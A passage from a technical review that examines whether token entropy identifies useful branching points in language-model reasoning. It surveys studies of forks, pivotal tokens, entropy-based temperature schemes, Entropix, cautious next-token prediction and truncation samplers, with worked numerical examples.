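A rule that maximises information reveals X and obtains 5% of the available value. In general, when ε is below 2q, it obtains a fraction ε/(2q), which approaches zero as ε shrinks. A model faces a similar choice if it gives two phrasings equal probability and is 90% sure of a sign in an equation. It is less certain about the phrasing, but an error in the sign would ruin the solution.

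In the other direction, Tuisov proves that a computation which provides very little information cannot be worth much. If the loss depends only on Z and lies between 0 and Lmax, then

value ≤ Lmax √(I/2),

where I is the information gain in nats. The proof has two main steps. When the program's beliefs change, the lowest loss it can expect changes by at most Lmax times the total variation distance between the old and new beliefs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the beliefs have moved, and the average divergence is the information gain.

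The bound is loose: for revealing X, it gives 0.59, more than 100 times the true value of 0.005. It also tightens slowly as the information gain shrinks, because it depends on the square root of the gain. It guarantees that a computation raises the probability of a correct answer by at most one percentage point only when the information gain is at most 0.0002 nats.

### Confident mistakes

This bound does not justify skipping every position with low token entropy, because it concerns information about the right answer, while token entropy measures how the model spreads its probability. Suppose a model gives "3" a probability of 99% and "4" a probability of 1%, but in similar cases "3" is correct only 60% of the time and "4" is correct the other 40%. The token entropy is 0.056 nats. A checker that reveals the correct digit provides 0.67 nats of information and raises the chance of being right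 from 0.6 to 1, so its value is 0.4. Putting the token entropy into the formula instead would give a limit of 0.17, which is less than the checker's actual value.

Low entropy does limit what ordinary resampling can discover. In ten attempts, the model would have only a 10% chance of writing "4" at least once. Forcing the unlikely token and checking what follows can reveal the error, but an entropy threshold would never do this here. EDEN's theory does not rule out this kind of error, because it only concerns finding more probable text.

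According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), entropy would accurately represent uncertainty if the training data matched the real distribution of responses and the model had learned that distribution without bias. Neither condition is realistic. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that were not due to missing knowledge. They took factual questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then used prompts with the same meaning to induce wrong answers. In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors. The study counted any answer that differed from the dataset's as wrong, so some may have been correct answers worded differently.

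Low entropy can also accompany an answer that is neither right nor wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to admit ignorance can write "I don't know" with as little entropy as a correct fact. Gwak and colleagues warn that low entropy during reasoning may mean either that the model has converged on an answer or that it has committed to a wrong path too early.

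Entropy is still related to error. *REWIND* (2026) compared right and wrong responses to the same question on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that the wrong ones had higher average token entropy for 88% of questions. Across individual responses, average entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.746. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results on harder mathematics and science questions. For three of their five models, entropy over the 20 most likely tokens was near or below chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For a fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures of certainty were near chance. The strength of the relationship therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. Even a strong correlation over whole responses would not show where in a response the mistake is.

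### Two forks

The uncertainty at a position doesn't determine how much branching there helps. For example, at fork A, a model might give each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and solve the problem 60% of the time after either one. At fork B, it might give one token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, but solve the problem only 20% of the time after the likely token and 80% of the time after the unlikely one.

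With two attempts, the program can either draw two ordinary samples or force one attempt through each token. The table gives the probability that at least one attempt is correct, assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently after the fork.

| | Fork A | Fork B |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| One ordinary sample | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Two ordinary samples | 0.84 | 0.45 |
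| One attempt through each token | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gain from a second ordinary sample | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Further gain from forcing both tokens | 0 | 0.39 |

At fork B, for example, one ordinary sample succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so two samples both fail with probability 0.74², or about 0.55. Forcing one attempt through each token reduces that probability to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

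An entropy rule would branch at A first. Branching there would raise the success rate from 0.60 with one attempt to 0.84 with two (pass@2), but so would drawing a second ordinary sample. Branching does better than a second ordinary sample only at B. Comparing branching with a single greedy or sampled answer would not show this difference, because the measured gain would include the benefit of a second attempt as well as any benefit from the choice of position.

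If f₁ and f₂ are the failure rates after the two tokens and p is the probability of the first, forcing both tokens improves on two ordinary samples by

(p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂)² − f₁f₂.

When the failure rates are equal, the gain from forced branching is zero for every p, and so for every level of entropy. When p is 0.5, the gain simplifies to ((f₁ − f₂)/2)². A fork with B's success rates but an even split would gain only 0.09, compared with 0.39 at B. Ordinary sampling already tries both tokens fairly often when entropy is high, so forcing both adds most when the model strongly favours the worse one.

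Forcing one attempt through each token can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the success rates at B were swapped, so that the likely token succeeded 80% of the time. Two ordinary samples would then succeed with probability 0.93, and forcing one attempt through each token would lower this to 0.84. The token probabilities and entropy are the same as at B, but forcing both tokens now reduces accuracy by nine percentage points instead of raising it by 39.

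All these figures assume a checker that can recognise a correct attempt, and they count attempts, not tokens. Branching from a shared beginning saves tokens at both A and B because the model doesn't have to generate that beginning again. But this saving comes from reusing text, so it would also be available at low-entropy positions.

### More attempts or a better place

A signal can help decide how many times to attempt a question without helping decide where those attempts should diverge. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions, each answered ten times. For one question, nine answers are correct and all ten have a certainty score of 1. For the other, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. Pooling the 20 answers gives an AUROC of 0.9, but the score cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either question.

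In their experiments, certainty was better at identifying questions that a model would probably get right than at identifying the right response to a given question. They used certainty early in the reasoning to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. This reached 79.5% accuracy with 17.6% as many tokens as majority voting over 256 responses, which reached 78.7%. Most of the benefit comes from generating fewer unnecessary responses, and none of it depends on finding a good place to branch.

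In *Branching Policy Optimization*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) branch an agent's training runs at the steps with the highest entropy, on the grounds that this "maximises the diversity of return outcomes per sibling". But high entropy does not guarantee diverse outcomes. If both tokens at an even fork always lead to success, the outcomes do not differ at all, and at fork A they differ only because of what happens after the fork. He and colleagues also prove that comparing branches with a shared beginning reduces noise in training, but the proof applies to any branch point, so it gives no reason to prefer one with high entropy. They considered branching where estimated values disagree and rejected it, partly because it requires a separate value model whose errors are large early in training. Experiments on branch placement also raise doubts about token entropy. For instance, *Difficulty-Adaptive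 Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports better results with entropy measured over sentences.

Experiments with game-playing agents give the clearest measurement of the difference between extra attempts and better choices. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) copied the state of a simulated game, ran the same agent forward from it seven times, and continued from the end of the best run. This raised the average score by 12.8% in Craftax, a survival game, while picking one of the seven runs at random gave no improvement.

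At 84.9% of the branching decisions, however, all seven runs began with the same action. When Admoni and colleagues gave every run the same random events, the average advantage of the best run over the mean fell by 69%. Most of the gain had come from keeping a lucky outcome of an action the agent would have taken anyway. A rule that branched only where the agent's proposed actions disagreed would have missed most of these opportunities. A weaker agent had more room to choose better actions. Its runs all began with the same action at only 15.1% of decisions, and differences between first actions explained 40.5% of the variation in score, compared with 3.1% for the stronger agent.

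These results suggest directly predicting the benefit of branching. Admoni and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from the current state of the game, how far the best run would exceed the average, and branched only where the prediction was high. In Craftax, this kept 69% of the improvement with 48% as many branching decisions, but the data were too noisy to show that each decision had become more productive. The method did not help in Asterix, where useful opportunities were spread more evenly and branching at regular intervals worked better.

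*Re-FORC* (2025) applies the same principle to language models. It predicts how much further reasoning would improve the expected reward, subtracts a penalty for the computation, and stops when the difference is no longer positive. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched the accuracy of an earlier method for controlling reasoning length while using 26% less computation on average.

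## What high-entropy positions in reasoning text turn out to be

Branching at high-entropy positions saves effort only if enough of those positions are real choices between approaches. Researchers have checked this by reading the words at those positions and, more recently, by changing the words and having the model regenerate the rest of the text.

### The words with the highest entropy

Wang and colleagues call high-entropy positions forks. They had Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at a temperature of 1, and recorded the entropy at more than a million tokens. Assuming natural logarithms, the entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 nats at 20%. When entropy is below 0.01 nats, the most likely token has a probability of at least 99%, so the next token was nearly certain at about half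 of the positions.

Wang and colleagues use 0.672, the 80th percentile of this sample, as their entropy threshold for a fork. The 20% share therefore follows from the definition and doesn't measure how many decisions the model makes. In a 10,000-token solution, the top 20% would be 2,000 positions, far more than the number of times the solution is likely to change direction.

One study averaged the entropy over all occurrences of each token that appeared more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages include connectives such as "wait", "unless" and "thus", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "assume" and "define". Those with the lowest averages include word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

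This ranking doesn't show what most high-entropy positions contain. A word that appears 150 times can top the list, while a common word with a lower average could account for far more of the 200,000 or so positions above the threshold. The ranking also leaves out the tokens the model might have written instead, and how much the choice matters depends on those. Wang and colleagues support their reading with an experiment in which lowering the temperature did more harm at high-entropy positions than elsewhere. But the experiment changed all the high-entropy positions together, so it cannot show how many of them are forks.

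They also found that reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well for an 8-billion-parameter model as training on all of them. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on a random 20% of tokens as a control. It averaged 33.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 34.4% after training on high-entropy tokens only and 34.4% after training on all tokens. The gap between random and high-entropy tokens is smaller than the variation between runs. At this model size, good results from training on high-entropy tokens are therefore weak evidence that those tokens are decisions.

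Li, Wu and colleagues also measured how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text at each token. Across 97,995 tokens, this spread had a weak negative correlation with next-token entropy (−0.19). A positive correlation would be expected if high-entropy positions were mostly places where the model draws together many parts of the argument. The researchers suggest that an uncertain step may depend on only a few premises, while a predictable transition may draw on many parts of the text.

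### Planning phrases

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first identified the words that plan a solution and then checked whether those words had high entropy. Their idea was that planning language is reusable, so a phrase like "let's try a different approach" fits many more problems than one like "so we add 5 to both sides".

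To identify planning tokens, researchers extracted phrases of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions. A language model converted each phrase into a vector representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped phrases with similar vectors, so that different wordings of the same move counted together. The researchers then calculated the share of solutions containing at least one phrase from each group and kept the 20% of groups with the highest shares. A token counts as a planning token if it appears as part of a phrase in one of these groups. All other tokens count as execution tokens.

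Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in that group were planning tokens. For example, if a text of 1,000 tokens has 45 planning tokens and 27 of them are among the 300 with the highest entropy, then 60% of planning tokens have high entropy, but only 9% of high-entropy tokens do planning.

| | High entropy | Lower entropy | Total |
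|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tokens | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Execution tokens | 273 | 682 | 955 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Entropy is informative in this example, since 60% of planning tokens have high entropy, compared with 29% of execution tokens. Branching at all 300 high-entropy tokens would reach 27 of the 45 planning tokens, about twice as many as branching at 300 random positions. But the other 273 branches would start at execution tokens, partly because the threshold is generous. With only 45 planning tokens in the text, even a perfect signal could place no more than 15% of 300 branches on them. A stricter threshold would help if the highest-entropy tokens are planning tokens, but not if they are words with many synonyms.

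The labels could miss some planning tokens and wrongly include others. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe their list of phrases as precise but not exhaustive, so the count probably leaves out some high-entropy planning tokens. It also includes every word in a listed phrase, although the last words of "we can use the fact that" are highly predictable from the first. They expected planning phrases to appear in many solutions but rarely within each one. The steps they describe check only the first property, so stock phrases with no strategic role could get onto the list. Removing a random 30% of the phrases barely changed their training curves, which suggests that no particular phrase matters much but doesn't test whether the list captures planning.

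They interpret many of the remaining high-entropy tokens as variations in phrasing or calculation that leave the overall plan unchanged. Different phrasing usually leads to the same answer, but if a model is unsure whether an intermediate result is 3 or 4, its choice may change the answer even though the plan stays the same. The figure of under 10% therefore underestimates the share of high-entropy tokens that matter.

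Gwak and colleagues tried to interpret entropy peaks by reading whole reasoning steps. From Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, they selected the steps whose average entropy was more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a correct solution to a problem about randomly pairing the letters A to L, the high-entropy steps include a question about how to calculate the probability, a remark that two results conflict, and a routine deduction about which letters remain.

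In one study, no pattern in the text of high-entropy steps reliably separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, words such as "wait" and "alternatively" were sometimes more common in correct solutions. The results suggest that high entropy can accompany both productive exploration and confusion.

### Pivotal tokens

A token's importance depends on what follows it, so it cannot be judged from the token's wording alone. Microsoft's technical report on its Phi-4 model (2024) calls a token pivotal if writing it sharply changes the probability that the model will reach a correct answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) also looks for important tokens, using resampling to find where a different token leads to a different outcome.

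These definitions do not use entropy, but there is a mathematical connection. Let p(i) be the probability of token i, and let v(i) be the probability that the model eventually succeeds after writing it. Before the model chooses a token, its probability of success is the average Σ p(j) v(j). Writing token i changes this by

change = v(i) − Σ p(j) v(j) = (1 − p(i)) (v(i) − u(i)),

where u(i) is the average success rate after the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Both success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the change cannot be larger than 1 − p(i) in either direction.

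Wang and colleagues measured an entropy below 0.01 nats at half of positions. Writing the most likely token at one of these positions can therefore change the probability of success by at most one percentage point. That token may still be a mistake, but the model was almost certain to write it, so its probability of success was already low. Only an unlikely token can be pivotal at such a position, and ordinary sampling rarely selects one.

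High entropy makes a large change in the probability of success possible but doesn't guarantee one. At fork A in the previous section, neither token changes that probability, while at fork B, where entropy is lower, the unlikely token raises it from 26% to 80%. Very low entropy can rule out much of a text, but finding the pivotal tokens in the rest requires estimating what happens after each option.

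### Replacing a token and regenerating the text

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, test a token's effect by replacing it and having the model continue from there. They designed the method to exclude false forks, where entropy is high only because the likely tokens are near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's".

Their main task is to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact, such as a count of treasury shares that appears in both a table and a paragraph. The answer is yes or no. A version of Qwen3-8B first writes a response by greedy decoding, and the procedure then works as follows:

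1. It selects the five positions in the response with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, it replaces the token with each of the three most likely alternatives.
3. It generates ten continuations from each replacement, at a temperature of 0.7.
4. It counts the position as a fork if, for at least one replacement, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original.

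This takes 150 continuations per response, or about six million for a test set of 40,000 cases. The method is therefore practical for research but not for deciding where to branch while a model answers a question.

Pang and colleagues identify three forks in one response: a word that determines the meaning of an accounting item, the choice between 2024 and 2023, and the choice between "different" and "consistent" in the conclusion. None of them is a connective. The last fork also shows a limit of the test, because a word that states the conclusion will nearly always pass, even if the earlier reasoning has already settled the answer.

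The words at forks also depended on how the model was trained. When it was trained on human-written explanations and then with reinforcement learning, its forks were often at task-related words, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, or given the explanations only as hints, had more forks at words like "but", "if" and "because". The version with task-related forks was the most accurate, at 90.3%, compared with 88.1% and 89.1% for the other two. Since typical fork words differ even between versions of the same model, a list drawn from one model's reasoning on math problems is a poor guide to forks elsewhere.

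The procedure lacks a control in which the original token stays in place. Continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7 will sometimes reach a different answer even when the token is unchanged. If a model usually answers "no" to a question but its greedy response happens to end in "yes", most continuations from an early position may end in "no" whichever token they start with, and the position would then count as a fork.

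Trying three alternatives makes false positives more likely. If each alternative leads to a different answer 40% of the time, none usually changes the outcome. Assuming all continuations are independent, the chance that at least six of ten give a different answer is about 17% for one alternative, but 42% for at least one of three.

The test can show that some high-entropy positions are not forks, but it cannot find forks at lower entropy because it covers only the five positions with the highest entropy. Pang and colleagues report which words most often pass. Judging entropy as a signal for branching also requires knowing what share of the positions fail and whether the changed answers are better, since a replacement that reliably turns a right answer into a wrong one also passes.

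### Banning a token throughout the text

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained to imitate a 30-billion-parameter one. They chose 200 frequent tokens on which the two models persistently disagreed even after this training. They banned these tokens one at a time, setting the banned token's logit to minus infinity at every step so that the smaller model could never write it.

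With no tokens banned, the smaller model scored 75.0% on MATH-500 and 75.2% on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues counted a token as important if banning it reduced accuracy by at least one percentage point and the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level. Seven tokens met this standard on MATH-500, including "certain", "strategic" and "Initialize", and three different tokens met it on IFEval. No ban significantly improved accuracy.

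Jiang and colleagues found that the effect of banning a token was almost unrelated to its average entropy. They measured entropy in the smaller model before and after the final stage of training, and in the larger model. All three correlations were 0.06 on MATH-500 and between −0.07 and −0.03 on IFEval. They conclude that the tokens a model needs are not the high-entropy forking tokens described in earlier work.

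This conclusion is too strong, because most of the measured changes in accuracy could be noise. With 200 tests per benchmark at the 5% level, about ten should be significant by chance, but only seven were on one benchmark and three on the other. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even if entropy predicted which tokens matter, it could not correlate strongly with changes that are mostly random.

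Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the direction of the changes instead. All ten significant changes were decreases, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the changes were independent and increases and decreases were equally likely. But the changes are not independent, because all bans tested on the same benchmark are compared with the same baseline score. If that baseline was slightly too high by luck, every ban tested on that benchmark would look more harmful than it was.

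The results also contain an inconsistency. The 100 tokens with the greatest persistent disagreement include every digit from 0 to 9, and all 100 are supposed to be among the 200 tested. Yet no digit is among the seven tokens whose removal reduced accuracy on MATH-500, although a model that cannot write "1" should fail many problems whose answers contain it. Either the bans or the list of tested tokens probably differed from the description.

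Even a reliable version of this experiment would provide little evidence about branching. A model that cannot write "however" can often write "but", so banning a word mainly tests whether the model can replace it. Branching leaves every word available and compares what follows different choices at one position. The same word can introduce a routine simplification in one sentence and a wrong turn in another, and averaging the entropy over all its occurrences hides that difference. The 200 tokens may also not be typical of high-entropy tokens, since Jiang and colleagues selected them for disagreement between two models.

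### Errors and decisions near entropy peaks

Some evidence does link entropy peaks to important moments in reasoning. In *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025) examined 50 cases that coincided with a spike in entropy and found that 39 (78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 87%) led to a flawed step. They use this result to motivate branching at such spikes.

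The count doesn't include an error rate for steps without a spike. A spike would be a strong warning if only 20% of those steps were flawed, but no warning at all if 78% were. A weak model could have a high error rate throughout a text. Li, Callanan and colleagues' example comes from Llama-3.2-1B solving a problem from a finance exam, and with ordinary decoding this model answered only 30% of the questions correctly at the exam's first level and 26% at the second. One early mistake can also make many later steps wrong.

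A higher error rate at spikes would not by itself justify branching there, because the alternatives may be wrong too. The relevant comparison is how often another likely token avoids the error at spikes versus at other positions.

Xing, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding*, studied decisions instead of errors. Their model, OmniAgent, answers questions about long videos over several turns, choosing in each turn which frames, audio or clip to examine next. The researchers gave Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro the full record of each successful attempt and asked it to pick the turn that most determined what followed. In 79.2% of cases, that turn's average token entropy was above the average for the whole attempt.

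The missing base rate here is the share of ordinary turns with above-average entropy. It would be 50% if the values were spread symmetrically around the average, but a few very confident turns can pull the average down and leave most of the others above it. Xing and colleagues describe an attempt to identify which company appears in a video but is not mentioned in the audio. A routine scan of the video has an entropy of 0.397, the fork has 0.927, and a later check has 0.790. These values average 0.705, so the later check is also above average, although it is not the fork.

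Gemini-2.5-Pro also read the text of each turn before choosing. A turn in which OmniAgent weighs several possibilities may look decisive and have high entropy even if the choice did not affect the result. The analysis leaves out failed attempts, where uncertain turns may not have led to progress. Each turn contains an observation, reasoning and an action, so its average entropy does not identify the token at which to branch.

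## Changing how the next token is sampled when entropy is high

A program can use entropy while generating only one text by changing how it samples each token. This usually adds almost no computation, but it rarely shows what text would have followed a different token.

### Different temperatures for high and low entropy

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model reasons better with more randomness at high-entropy positions than elsewhere. They divided the logits z by a temperature T that depended on the entropy H:

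probabilities = softmax(z/T), with T = T₁ if H > 0.672 and T = T₂ otherwise.

In tests on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, one temperature varied while the other stayed at 1. Moderately raising T₁, the temperature at high-entropy positions, improved the average score. Raising T₂, the temperature at the other positions, gave much worse results and could make the model write nonsense. Lowering T₁ hurt the score considerably more than lowering T₂.

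Arithmetic explains part of this contrast. Half of the tokens in the sample had an entropy below 0.01 nats, where lowering the temperature changes almost nothing but raising it can change a lot. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and 1,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the likely token's probability falls to 24%. T₂ also applies to four times as many positions as T₁. A more even test would change the two groups of distributions by the same total amount, rather than their temperatures by the same amount.

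The improvement from a higher T₁ is more informative. With v(i) again standing for the probability of success after token i, and with everything after a position unchanged, raising the temperature there changes the average success rate at the rate

−Cov(z, v)/T²,

where Cov is the covariance between a token's logit and its success rate under the current probabilities. More randomness therefore raises average accuracy only if the less likely tokens tend to lead to better results. The gain that Wang and colleagues found suggests that the model was too confident in its preferred tokens at high-entropy positions, or that randomness helped in another way, for instance by breaking up repetition.

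The two forks discussed earlier show how little temperature can do compared with branching. At fork B, where the model gives 90% probability to the worse of two tokens, a temperature of 2 raises the better token's probability from 10% to 25% and the success rate from 26% to 35%. Following both tokens and using a checker would raise the success rate to 84%. If the likely token were the better one, the same temperature would lower the success rate from 74% to 65%. At fork A, where two equally likely tokens are equally good, temperature has no effect.

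The experiment also provides little evidence about two-way choices. The entropy of a choice between two tokens exceeds 0.672 nats only if the split is about 60/40 or closer to even, and a temperature of 2 only changes 60/40 to 55/45. Fork B has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the rule would give it T₂. Most of the effect of T₁ probably comes from positions with three or more plausible tokens. Each run also follows a single path, so we cannot tell from the scores whether a second path from the same position would have been worth the extra computation.

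### A temperature that rises with entropy

An earlier method replaces the threshold with a smooth curve. Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024), in *EDT*, which stands for entropy-based dynamic temperature, set the temperature at each token to

T = T₀ · 0.8^(θ/H),

where T₀ is the highest temperature allowed and θ controls how quickly the temperature falls as entropy decreases. The table gives the result for T₀ = 1, with H in nats.

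| Entropy | Temperature, θ = 0.1 | Temperature, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 4.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Zhang and colleagues' method never raises the temperature above T₀, so it only removes randomness compared with ordinary sampling at T₀, although they describe it as exploring more when the model is unsure. It removes the most randomness where entropy is low, which fits the finding that randomness does the most damage there.

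They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-13B separately for summarisation, translation and two kinds of question answering, and tested each version on 1,000 examples. Their main measure is the distance from an ideal score on both quality and variety, so lower is better. They judged quality by overlap with a reference text, and variety by how little the model's samples overlapped with each other.

| Task | Best fixed temperature | Best EDT setting |
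|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (XLSum) | 12.19 | 11.61 |
| Question answering (MS MARCO) | 12.44 | 12.15 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 19.73 | 19.60 |
| Question answering (QuAC) | 16.01 | 16.24 |

EDT did slightly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. It did better on all four under a rescaled version of the measure, but the rescaling depends on the worst scores in the experiment, which depend on the settings Zhang and colleagues tried.

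The settings affected the score far more than the method did. On MS MARCO with T₀ fixed at 1, the score ranged from 12.35 to 16.57 depending on θ, while the best EDT setting beat the best fixed temperature by only 0.29. EDT also has two settings to adjust instead of one, which gives it more chances to produce a good score.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure based only on the top token's probability, the best score on MS MARCO was 12.41, almost the same as with a fixed temperature. On summarisation, setting one temperature for the whole text from the entropy of its first token gave 12.30, slightly worse than the best fixed temperature. These results suggest that it helps to measure the whole distribution and to do so at every token, although the differences are small.

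### Entropix and its four responses

Entropix drew wide attention online when a developer known as xjdr released it in 2024. In *entropix*, xjdr described the aim as imitating the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1 by changing only the sampler, without further training. Entropix uses both entropy and varentropy. In an October 2024 blog post, *What is entropix doing?*, Kellogg interpreted the project's diagram as follows.

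| Entropy | Varentropy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Take the most likely token |
| High | Low | Insert a token that prompts further reasoning |
| Low | High | Branch and compare the results |
| High | High | Draw again |

Unlike most later methods, this scheme branches where entropy is low but varentropy is high. High varentropy is meant to indicate that very different continuations are possible. However, varentropy is computed from a single next-token distribution, so it is zero when the only two candidate tokens are equally likely, even if one begins a correct proof and the other begins one that cannot succeed.

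Low entropy combined with high varentropy often comes from a long tail of unlikely tokens. In the earlier example with 99% on one token and 1% spread over 1,000 others, entropy is 0.13 nats and varentropy is 1.3. A second branch there would start with a token with a probability of one in 100,000.

In the scheme's favour, varentropy ranks the two forks correctly, at 0.43 for fork B and zero for fork A, while entropy ranks them in the wrong order. But this is partly luck, because varentropy would be the same if the success rates at B were swapped, in which case branching there would do harm.

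xjdr wrote that the first evaluation results "look incredible" but gave no scores on the project page. The example that Kellogg discusses is a single answer in which a model with one billion parameters correctly finds that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. One correct answer cannot separate the effect of the sampler from luck. Entropix is therefore more important as an early version of the idea than as evidence for it.

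### Sampling several short continuations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Next Token Prediction*, let the model look a few words ahead before it commits. Their method, CNTP, works as follows:

1. It computes the entropy H of the next token.
2. It sets the number of trials to N = 10(H − 0.01)/1.49, rounded down, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10.
3. If N is 1, it draws a single token as usual.
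4. Otherwise, it draws N separate continuations, each ending at the next punctuation mark.
5. It keeps the continuation with the lowest perplexity, which here means the exponential of the average surprise of the tokens in that continuation.

The program starts drawing more than one continuation at about 0.31 nats. It draws four for an even choice between two tokens and ten at any position above 1.5 nats. The method explores where entropy is high but then selects for high probability, so the final text can be less random than an ordinary sample.

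Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; 200 harder problems from MATH; and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per answer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 79.8% (150) | 41.5% (290) | 72.9% (60) |
| Ordinary sampling | 79.4% (150) | 41.5% (290) | 72.0% (60) |
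| CNTP | 81.6% (460) | 47.1% (870) | 73.2% (350) |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 82.3% (740) | 48.0% (1,460) | 72.9% (310) |
| Majority vote, 40 answers | 84.8% (6,030) | 56.0% (11,700) | 76.2% (2,450) |

CNTP's clearest gain is on MATH, where it solves about 11 more of the 200 problems. A smaller model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, also improved there, from 27.9% to 37.7%. But CNTP uses three times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems and nearly six times as many on StrategyQA. Three times as many tokens would be enough for a majority vote over three complete answers, but the comparison uses 40 answers, so it doesn't show whether short continuations are a better use of the extra tokens.

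The temperatures also differed on two of the three tasks. Ordinary sampling used 0.6 throughout, while CNTP used 1.2 on GSM8K, 0.8 on StrategyQA and 0.6 on MATH. Temperature could therefore explain part of the difference on GSM8K and StrategyQA, but not the gain on MATH.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried two variants to find out how much entropy contributed. One drew six continuations at every position regardless of entropy, and the other reversed the rule, drawing fewer where entropy was higher.

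| Number of continuations | GSM8K | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six | 81.1% | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Fewer when entropy is high | 81.2% | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| More when entropy is high | 81.6% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

On GSM8K, the reversed rule gained 1.8 percentage points over ordinary sampling, compared with 2.2 for CNTP. Most of CNTP's benefit there therefore came from drawing short continuations and filtering them, rather than from doing so where entropy was high. The entropy rule may still save tokens, but the comparison covers only accuracy.

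On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both variants instead fell into repeating the same text, probably because they kept selecting the most predictable continuation where the model was already confident. Entropy was useful here for identifying where to leave the sampling unchanged.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove that CNTP is at least as accurate as a single sample, assuming that the correct continuation has the lowest perplexity whenever it is sampled. Their results cast doubt on this assumption for longer texts. When they sampled complete GSM8K answers and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, accuracy fell from 79.2% with two answers to 76.1% with 40, below greedy decoding. Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one is correct, so the loss must come from the selection. Perplexity seems to be useful for filtering out oddly worded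 phrases but not for choosing between whole solutions.

CNTP adds little to majority voting on the larger model. Combining the two raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.8% to 85.2% and tripled the number of tokens. On the smaller model, the combination raised MATH accuracy from 29.5% to 41.0% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.3% to 71.7%.

### Changing which tokens stay in the draw

Truncation methods remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens that together make up a fixed share of the probability, so it can include hundreds of unlikely tokens when the distribution is flat. Min-p, introduced in 2024, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction, often 0.1, of the top token's. Its cutoff therefore depends only on the top token's probability and ignores how the rest of the probability is spread.

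Top-H uses entropy itself. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, look for the set of tokens with the most probability, subject to

H(q) ≤ 0.4 H(p),

where p is the original distribution and q is the distribution over the tokens kept, rescaled to add up to one. They prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Top-H therefore adds tokens in order of probability and stops before the entropy of q exceeds the limit.

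*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) uses a cut-off with nothing to tune except the temperature. It keeps every token whose probability is at least Σ p², the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. This cut-off equals exp(−H₂), where H₂ is the second-order Rényi entropy, so it falls and generally admits more tokens as the distribution spreads out.

The rules keep very different numbers of tokens in distribution A, the even choice between two tokens, and distribution B, with its long tail.

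| Rule | Tokens kept in A | Tokens kept in B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 801 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Top-H, limit 0.4 | 1 | 261 |
| p-less | 2 | 1 |

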